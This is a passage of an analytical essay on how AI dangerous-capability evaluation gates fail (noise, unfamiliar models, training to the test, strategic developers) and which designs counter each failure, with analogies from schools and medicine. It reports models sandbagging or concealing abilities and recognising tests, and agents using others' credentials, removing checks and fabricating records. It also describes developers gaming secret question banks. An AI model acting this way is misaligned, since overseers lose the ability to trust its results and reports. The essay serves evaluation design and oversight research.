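Under a strict definition, the adversarial effect also requires the agent's goals to differ from the regulator's. A developer that shares the government's aim and believes its model's refusals work is therefore not an adversary, even though the government decides whether the model can be released. The developer's mistake is much closer to a causal effect in which the government sets the threshold and the developer changes the model.

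A model is equally dangerous whether its developer misleads only itself or also a government, but the difference affects who is likely to discover the mistake. A developer that misleads only itself has the training records and a reason to check them, while one that misleads a government may not want anyone to check them.

### Objections to the classification

Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposed "(at least) four" mechanisms. A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional effects may not be instances of Goodhart's law and that the adversarial category is too broad.

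The objection to regressional effects depends on the definition, and the reply considers four:

- When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.
- A statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.
- Attempts to achieve a goal through an imperfect proxy often fail.
- Such attempts often fail by more than the proxy's known imperfection would explain.

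The reply tests these definitions on the relationship between height and skill at basketball. Choosing by height alone won't find the best player, who is not the tallest. But if taller players are better on average all the way up, height is as good a guide among very tall people as among others. The only failure is the one to expect from any imperfect measure. Regressional effects therefore fit only the third definition. The reply argues for the fourth, because "Goodhart" suggests that something unexpected has gone wrong.

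Selection does worsen one statistic, the correlation between score and true capability. In the worked example, it is 0.71 among all the models but only 0.44 among those that pass. The reply discusses this drop but doesn't treat it as a reason to keep the category. The correlation falls because the passing models have a narrower range of scores, while the test's error for any given model is unchanged.

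If the reply is right, the first row of the table describes ordinary measurement error rather than a Goodhart effect. An honest developer that tested each finished model once and never altered it would then face only extremal effects and whatever the model did in response to the test. But 132 of the 240 models that passed in the worked example would still be dangerous, so a gatekeeper would have to deal with the measurement error anyway.

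The reply objects to the adversarial category partly because its definition refers to agents, while the other effects have statistical definitions. This makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap. The reply eventually accepts the mixture and keeps the category, but suggests dividing it further. One possible subdivision is badly shaped incentives. Suppose people who earn up to $100,000 pay 10% of their income in tax, and people who earn more pay 15% of all of it. Someone earning $100,000 would lose about $5,000 by earning one more dollar. A pass threshold creates a similar incentive for a developer whose model is just over it.

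Another candidate is corrupted information, where an agent has enough control over the reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. The reply compares this with executives at the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, who had bonuses for high earnings and inflated the company's earnings statements. A developer that makes only a weak effort to elicit a model's capabilities near the threshold is responding to the badly shaped incentive, and one that leaves its worst result out of a report is corrupting the information, though the two often occur together.

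In the discussion below the reply, Manheim conceded that the adversarial form was less clear than the others and needed more work. In his later view, every failure involving several agents could also happen to a single agent, but it arises because the agents' goals conflict or they fail to coordinate. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* moves further from the original scheme and sorts the causes under three headings, none of which refers to an adversary.

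If Manheim is right, the adversarial row of the table explains why somebody caused an error in a score or left it in place, whereas the other three rows (noise, unfamiliar models and interventions) explain how the score came to be wrong. A column for each agent that might want a wrong score, including the model, could replace the adversarial row. The conclusion about honest developers would still hold, because the other three rows don't depend on anybody's motives.

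### Lenient choices under pressure

Competition may lead companies to resolve doubts in their own favor. Frontier developers test too few models for anyone to measure how much this affects their results, but researchers have studied similar pressures in schools and medicine.

High-school students in New York State have to pass the Regents Examinations to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at the students' own schools marked them. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City inflated more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have been just below a pass line. These inflated scores made up about 6% of all the tests.

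Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive for the manipulation, since teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. They found that school accountability rules, performance pay and graduation rules, which might have rewarded schools and teachers for higher pass rates, could not explain the pattern. Within a school, the amount of manipulation depended on which teachers marked the exam.

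A state rule meant to improve accuracy made score manipulation easier. It required schools to re-mark mathematics and science exams with scores from 60 to 64, just under the pass mark of 65. Manipulation fell by about 80% when the state told schools in 2011 to stop re-marking near misses, and it disappeared the next year, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

These teachers knew they were raising scores, so this is evidence about good motives more than about unconscious bias. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the effect was adversarial, with the state as regulator and the teachers as agents, even though the teachers meant well. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking more advanced courses by about 10, probably because some students moved on without a solid grasp of the basics.

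Discretion can have a large effect even if nobody changes a score. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US public institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on.

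Researchers registered all the later trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication, and had to declare their main outcome in advance. None of the earlier researchers had done this, so they could measure many things and then emphasise whichever turned out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one showed a significant benefit, so Kaplan and Irvin argue that almost half might have reported a success under the old rules.

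Other things also changed around 2000. For instance, approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later treatments may have been less promising. But funding from drug companies doesn't seem to explain the earlier successes. At least 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, and nearly all of them found no benefit. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* reports a similar pattern in other fields, where registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone knows the results, tend to contain fewer positive findings.

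An AI developer has similar freedom if it runs a dozen dangerous-capability tests without deciding beforehand which ones count. After seeing the results, its staff may honestly come to believe that the reassuring tests were the most relevant.

Deadlines can affect the gatekeeper as well. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, and it risked losing fees that pay for its staff if it missed too many. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. Priority drugs had a six-month limit, and the approval rate among those still under review was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak.

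Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems afterwards. In a sample of 337 drugs, their odds of later getting the most serious kind of warning label were 3.27 times those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32.

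The FDA did not assign drugs to early or late approval at random, so drugs approved near a deadline may have differed in other ways. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs to try to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they could not eliminate it. Their explanation could hold even if no one at the FDA wanted a dangerous drug on the market. Missing a deadline has quick, visible consequences, while those of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. They found some evidence that the agency consulted its outside advisers less often after the deadlines came in, and its staff had complained of a rush to finish drug labels.

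A developer that runs its own gate may face all these pressures together, because it makes the product, marks the test, chooses which results to emphasise and sets the launch date. We can't tell from the studies how large the combined effect would be for AI models, but they make it hard to argue that good intentions are enough to keep a gate accurate.

### Can outsiders tell error from gaming?

A suspicious score is usually weak evidence of intent. Suppose 10% of developers are strategic, and a score just under the threshold occurs in 60% of their cases but only 20% of honest developers' cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a developer with such a score is strategic is

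(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25.

Someone who accused every developer with such a score would be wrong three times out of four. Three such scores from the same developer would raise the probability that the accusation is right from 25% to 75% if the scores were independent. But an honest developer might have several models near the threshold because the models resemble one another.

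Developers under pressure make the inference even harder. Suppose 10% of developers are strategic, 50% are well-meaning but under pressure, and 40% are fully honest, and that these groups score just under the threshold in 60%, 40% and 20% of cases respectively. After one such score, the probability that the developer is strategic is 18%, and the probability that it is either strategic or under pressure is 76%, up from 60%. An outsider would have some reason to suspect that the developer had been lenient, but little reason to accuse it of deceit.

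Outsiders could detect the manipulation in New York because they had enough scores to see the pile-up at the pass line. A company that tests a few models a year produces too few results to show such a pattern. Even with thousands of results, a pattern that looks like gaming can have an innocent explanation, as Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) found for drug trials in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*.

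Among trials with industry sponsors, 45.7% of the main results were statistically significant in phase II, which usually involves small groups of patients, compared with 70.6% in phase III, whose larger trials matter most for approval. For other sponsors, such as universities and government agencies, the figure hardly changed (34.7% and 34.8%). Companies abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, so the drugs that reach phase III should do better on average. The increase therefore doesn't show by itself that companies were improving their results when the most money was at stake.

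Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials with the phase III trials that followed them, to estimate how much of the rise this selection could explain.

| Sponsor | Rise in significant results | Rise left unexplained by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

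Selection explains nearly all of the rise for the largest companies but less than a third for the smaller ones. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumped at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some companies withheld unfavourable results. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval, showed no such jump. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

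Separating the two groups this way required not only the phase III results but also each drug's history and a comparison between outcomes that mattered a great deal and outcomes that mattered less. For AI models, the equivalent evidence would be a log of every checkpoint and test run, including abandoned ones, and a comparison of the effort staff put into dangerous-capability tests with the effort they put into benchmarks that help sell the model.

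A dated history of an evaluation gate would also show whether a developer changed its threshold or scoring before or after a model failed. From similar records of clinical trials, *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that researchers often changed a trial's registered main outcome after it had started or even finished, and that these changes were associated with reporting a significant result.

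How much a record helps depends on how much more common it is among strategic developers than among other developers. The percentages below are invented, and 10% of developers are again assumed to be strategic.

| What an outsider finds | Strategic developers | All other developers | Probability that the developer is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| It retested only after fails | 80% | 40% | 18% |
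| A score just under the threshold | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Much less effort on dangerous-capability tests than on sales benchmarks | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| A change to the scoring after a fail, with no reason recorded at the time | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| A failing score from a stronger private test, left out of the release decision | 30% | 1% | 77% |

Strategic developers often retest only after a failed test, but developers under pressure do too, so this is weak evidence of intent. The private test is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the developer had a better estimate of the danger and ignored it. The developer might still have had a reason to distrust that test, and notes written at the time would help show whether it did.

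With the same figures, finding no such test only slightly lowers the probability that the developer is strategic, from 10% to about 7%, because most strategic developers would have left no such record. A careful strategic developer might avoid running a stronger test so that nobody could later show what it knew.

A gatekeeper needs evidence of intent mainly to decide on a penalty. If a model's score is doubtful, the gatekeeper can refuse to release the model without knowing whether the cause was noise, haste or deceit.

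## Which gate designs counter which effect?

If most scores were doubtful, refusing every release with a doubtful score would block most releases, so a gatekeeper has good reason to design a gate that produces fewer doubtful scores. None of the six design choices in the table counters all four effects, and some reduce one effect while making another worse.

| Design | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Main cost |
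|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Large reduction | Covers small errors only | Covers small errors only | Slight reduction | More false alarms |
| Secret or replaced tests | No help; new questions can add error | Helps if the new tests suit new models | Prevents training on the test | Helps against developers, less against models | Others can't check the result |
| Outside testers with deep access | Some reduction | Some reduction | Large reduction if they see what changed | Largest reduction for developers | Time and exposure of secrets |
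| Open-ended expert attack | Can get worse | Reduction | Large reduction | Depends on who picks the attackers | Expert labour; results hard to compare |
| Staged release with monitoring | Reduction over time | Reduction over time | Reduction over time | Some reduction | Real users meet the danger |
| Safety case | Little change | Makes assumptions visible | Makes assumptions visible | Can get worse | Expert review and more judgement |

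### Safety buffers

Suppose a capability of 50 is dangerous and the test error has a standard deviation of 10. A gate that acts only at scores of 50 or above will pass a model exactly at the danger line half the time. If the gate acts at 35 instead, the model passes only when test error lowers its score by more than 15 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens about 7% of the time.

Suppose the test also understates this model's danger by b points, because the model is an unfamiliar kind or because its developer trained it to refuse the questions. With a buffer of w points and a test error of σ, the chance of a pass is Φ((b − w)/σ).

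| Points by which the test understates the danger | Chance of a pass if action starts at 50 | Chance of a pass if action starts at 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7% |
| 10 | 84% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 93% |

The buffer works well until b exceeds its width. A gatekeeper can measure σ by running the test repeatedly on one model, then choose a width that covers the noise. But those runs don't measure b, and in the earlier example of refusal training the score fell by 60 points while the danger barely changed.

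A buffer also does little against repeated fixing. In the earlier example, each round of fixes halved the failures on known tests. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 35 would have required only one more round, and the model would still have complied with 65% of other dangerous requests when it passed.

A buffer helps slightly against a strategic developer. A model with a true capability of 70 scores below a threshold of 50 if weak elicitation recovers less than about 71% of that capability. If a buffer lowers the threshold to 35, the elicitation has to recover less than half. A shortfall that large is harder to pass off as an ordinary mistake.

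This protection also makes safe models more likely to fail. A model with a true capability of 40 passes 84% of the time when action starts at 50, but only 31% of the time when it starts at 35.

### Secret and regularly replaced tests

A developer that never sees the test questions can't train its model to refuse them, by accident or on purpose. Secrecy therefore directly counters the kind of causal effect in which someone changes only the score. It doesn't reduce noise, stop a model from recognising the format of a test, or fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

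A secret question bank also becomes less secret each time it is used. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can usually record the questions testers send. Suppose a gatekeeper keeps a bank of 1,000 secret questions and draws 100 at random for each test. After each test, the developer trains the model to refuse the questions that were just asked, and nothing else. A model that can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions scores 60 on the first test and fails. About 10% of the questions in the second test are familiar, so it averages 54. By the third test, 19% are familiar, and the model passes with an average of about 49, though the training has removed none of its knowledge.

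The gatekeeper can prevent this by retiring questions after one use, which means paying experts to write new ones every time. New questions also introduce error. If the new set is ten points harder than the old one, every model will look ten points safer. Testers can check for this by giving both sets to an older model whose ability they know, although different questions may be hard for older and newer models.

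Another reason to replace tests regularly is that, as OpenAI notes, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in invented data or tool responses. Its studies also show that recognition can distort results in a surprising direction, as models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

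Keeping a test secret conflicts with letting outsiders reproduce it. Outsiders who have the questions, scoring code and settings can rerun the test, find faulty questions and compare models from different companies. But a developer can use the same material to prepare its model for the test, and questions about biological weapons might help an attacker. If the gatekeeper keeps everything secret, outsiders have to trust the score it reports.

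OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity. It published the perplexity of its models over time to help establish a common measure of progress, but InfoCom reports that the values come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. A regulator that adopted such a limit would be relying on values that each company calculated itself.

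*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends making audit procedures transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, while also protecting the criteria from gaming. One way to partly meet both goals is to publish the method and scoring code, keep the current questions private, and release each set of questions once it is retired. A second trusted laboratory could hold the current questions and repeat the test. The gatekeeper could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions in advance, to prove later that nobody changed them after seeing the result. Outsiders could then check a decision thoroughly once its questions were released, but until then they would have to trust those running the test.

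### Outside testers with deep access

An outside tester who chooses the prompts, tools and checkpoint removes most of the choices a strategic developer could use to lower a score. Access to training records addresses causal effects by letting the tester see whether the developer fixed the danger or only lowered the score. An outside test can also reduce noise, because a separate team with its own software is less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. Outsiders have no special advantage with a new kind of model, though they may question assumptions that the developer's staff no longer notice.

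The value of an outside assessment depends on how much access the assessor has. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments have relied on public information and public products. When developers do give more access, they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of existing practice. They see level 2, which gives auditors more private information and relies less on company statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. On this account, no audit available today could rule out strategic deception by a determined developer.

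The choice of auditor also creates a selection effect. A developer that approaches several auditors and publishes the first favourable report gains the same advantage as one that retests until it passes. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit.

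Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for weeks or months, are the main form of deep access that has started. They followed a smaller exercise in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the results. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

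Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR was receiving employee-level access and would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

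Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner. Experts quoted by CNA are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

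Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. That chapter bears directly on a dangerous-capability threshold, but SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work mostly concerns alignment and monitoring.

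| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
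| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None is assigned to check a dangerous-capability score against its threshold, either. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027 that would come closer to that check by including information on how test results influence release decisions.

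Whether this fulfils the September pledge is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

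The access rules matter more for detecting a strategic developer than for helping an honest one. An honest developer will volunteer an abandoned test run that the assessor didn't know to ask for. If the developer is strategic, the assessor might learn of the run only from an employee's casual remark or an old message. Apollo Research did secure one useful protection, which it calls "meta-transparency". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers should at least be able to distinguish a clean result from one limited by restricted access.

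OpenAI gave November as the start of the assessments, but Apollo gave no start date for its part, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These arrangements are all voluntary. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

### Open-ended expert attack

A gatekeeper can replace fixed test questions with a goal for experts, such as getting the model to give usable help with a cyberattack, and let them try whatever they like. The model passes if they fail within a budget of time and money agreed in advance.

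Testing by experts makes narrow fixes much less useful to a developer. If a model refuses only familiar wording, an expert will soon change the wording. Experts can also adapt to an unfamiliar kind of model, for example by giving an agent new tools, whereas a fixed quiz would keep measuring what the agent remembers.

Developers have used outside attackers for years. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outsiders spent several months testing versions of the model from different stages of training, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. AI agents can do similar work. OpenAI says the agents it uses to search for misbehaviour can alter a task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records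 without telling the user.

A successful attack proves the danger exists, but how much a failed one shows depends on the effort behind it. Suppose experts need an average of 200 hours to find a particular flaw and are equally likely to find it in any hour of searching. The chance that they miss it in h hours is e^(−h/200), which is 61% for a 100-hour campaign and 5% for a 600-hour one. Luck may matter more in such a campaign than in a long quiz, because the result can depend on whether one talented person has the right idea.

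Comparing the flaws that two independent teams find can give a rough estimate of how many both have missed. If one team finds 8 flaws, the other finds 6 and they have 4 in common, the usual estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they found 10, so about 2 remain. If they had only 1 in common, the estimate would be 48, of which they would have found 13. But the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, the large overlap will make the model look safer than it is.

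Expert attack is only as independent as the people who arrange it. A developer that wants a favorable result could hire inexperienced attackers, give them two days, and report truthfully that they found nothing. Even excellent attackers might fail to uncover an ability that a model conceals, unless they can fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. The method is also expensive, and its results are hard to compare over time because a later model may face a better team.

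### Staged release with monitoring

A developer can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Real use provides evidence that no test can, because the tasks are genuine and the model has fewer cues that it is being tested. The evidence also accumulates, so one lucky result matters less. If a test was invalid for the new model or a fix was superficial, the developer may discover this through monitoring before most people have access.

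However, monitoring detects a harm only after it has begun. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help once in a million conversations. A first stage with 200,000 conversations has an 18% chance of including such a case, and the chance of detecting one is only 9.5% if the monitor catches half of them. A stage with five million conversations would almost certainly include at least one case, but the model would give dangerous help about five times on average.

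Early users may also differ from later ones. A developer that starts with vetted customers for good security reasons will learn little about what criminals would do with the model. OpenAI adds that when safeguards block an action, the company can learn less about how the model would have behaved without them. Staged release is hardly possible for open weights, because the developer can't recall a downloaded copy.

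Stages can begin long before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A gate at release would therefore have come too late, however accurate its test.

In the stage-by-stage reviews OpenAI described in November, containment is the main protection during research. According to the Chinese news site ITHome's summary of OpenAI's account, frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet, and a "control room" system can stop research workloads from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. During internal use, employees can let a model reach the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment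 and on live monitoring. OpenAI says this system is already operating.

A fast shutdown limits the damage from a false pass only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI seems to recognise this. In its proposed industry limits, the criteria for crossing the first threshold would focus on whether developers can monitor their models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability rises, so a staged release may offer the least protection for the most capable models, for which the initial tests are also least reliable.

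### Safety cases

In a safety case, a test result is one piece of evidence in a structured argument. A developer might claim that a model is safe to release because novices cannot get meaningful help from it with a biological weapon. To support that claim with a low test score, the developer would also have to argue that its elicitation was strong, that the test still tracks success in a laboratory, that the model wasn't holding back, and that the safeguards work outside the test. If a passing score were enough for release, the developer would not have to argue any of this.

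Writing the claims down lets a reviewer challenge each one, though it doesn't make them true. It also shows how doubt adds up. If a conclusion depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 77%. The developer can strengthen the case by adding safeguards that would each prevent the harm alone. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 1,000 cases, but that figure doesn't apply if a single jailbreak can defeat all three.

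OpenAI's framework moved in this direction in April 2025. OpenAI said then that its Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026 and argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, it had a safety-case process that called for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

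A safety case carries an adversarial risk because it gives its author more freedom than a numerical threshold does. If a model scores 70 against a fixed threshold of 50, it has plainly failed the test. In a safety case, the developer could argue that the test exaggerates the danger. That might be true, as written biology tests probably did exaggerate the danger from novices in 2025. But when a company both writes and judges the argument, pressure to release can affect every step.

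Outside review is the natural remedy. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the evidence for it. A pass-or-fail result could not have recorded that the conclusion was probably right but poorly supported. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report, and published an updated review that covered the anticipated changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments around this kind of review, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

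### The argument over fixed gates

A fixed gate may still be useful even if a safety case can consider everything a fixed test leaves out. The argument for keeping one goes back to 2023, when companies were starting to write safety policies. Supporters of evaluation-gated scaling wanted companies to promise to stop making models larger when a model reached certain capabilities, and to resume only after meeting stated safety conditions.

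One proposal distinguished between testing whether a model could do something if it tried and testing whether it would try. It argued that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make the tests of ability reliable, but that nobody yet had a reliable test of a very capable model's intentions. It therefore recommended that companies use ability tests as their gate for now and openly leave a blank in their policies for a test of intentions. Companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, it argued, because they would give up only possible future profits, and governments could later turn the promises into law. It added that anyone who wanted a pause would need a condition for ending it anyway.

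One part of the case looks weaker now because dangerous capabilities don't seem to rise together as much as its supporters expected, so it matters more which ones a company measures. METR's time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, and high scores on written biology tests did not translate into clear help for novices in the laboratory. Ability is also harder to separate from intention, since a test of ability can fail when a model deliberately underperforms. But OpenAI's Astra classification shows that an ability test can still produce an unwelcome result in time to matter.

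Critics worried that the demand for concrete thresholds would lead people to measure whatever was easy to measure, and that as scores accumulated, the public and the researchers themselves would overestimate how much anyone understood. Supporters replied that their plan was explicit about which tests deserved trust and which did not exist yet. But when a policy calls for a test that doesn't exist, people are under pressure to produce one, and they may develop a test that everyone finds convincing before they develop one that works.

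People also disagreed about buffers. Some saw missing a dangerous capability as an engineering problem, because developers can make the chance of noticing early signs as high as they like by using more sensitive tests. Sceptics answered that a company would still have to cross from one level to the next at some point. If its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in scale would take a model to the next level, the policy might not settle whether to go ahead. The sceptics thought it would be safer to have the stronger protections in place before training the model than to add them afterwards.

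The engineering view seems right about noise and weak elicitation, where more work reliably gives a better answer. It is much less convincing about models that differ from all earlier ones, because testers can measure a test's sensitivity only to dangers they already know how to produce.

OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework allowed the company to deploy a model rated High once mitigations had lowered the rating to Medium. Some readers feared that a company would keep its models on the edge of being dangerous and tweak each one until problems stopped appearing in its tests. Defenders of the framework conceded that following it to the letter would not be enough, but argued that some tests are hard to game. If skilled attackers cannot demonstrate a problem with the safeguards in place, that is good evidence of safety even if the safeguards look improvised. They were also less worried about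 thorough changes, such as removing relevant biology from the training data, though a much more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge.

How much an expert red-teaming campaign shows when it finds no serious flaw depends largely on how many attempts the developer gets. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If a single campaign finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the model has no such flaw. But if the developer responds to each failure with a cosmetic change that leaves the flaw in place, then invites a new team, the chance that at least one of five campaigns misses the flaw is 67%. The gatekeeper can avoid most of this problem by giving each new team the earlier teams' successful attacks to build on.

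A gatekeeper could also keep the fixed threshold but make it binding only for high scores. A score at or above the threshold would trigger safeguards automatically, while a score below it would only let the developer present a safety case. Nobody could reinterpret the rule after an unwelcome result, and a developer that gamed the score would still have to defend its elicitation to a reviewer. However, a developer whose safe model reached the threshold by chance could not appeal, so the gatekeeper would need a precise test or safeguards that impose little burden.
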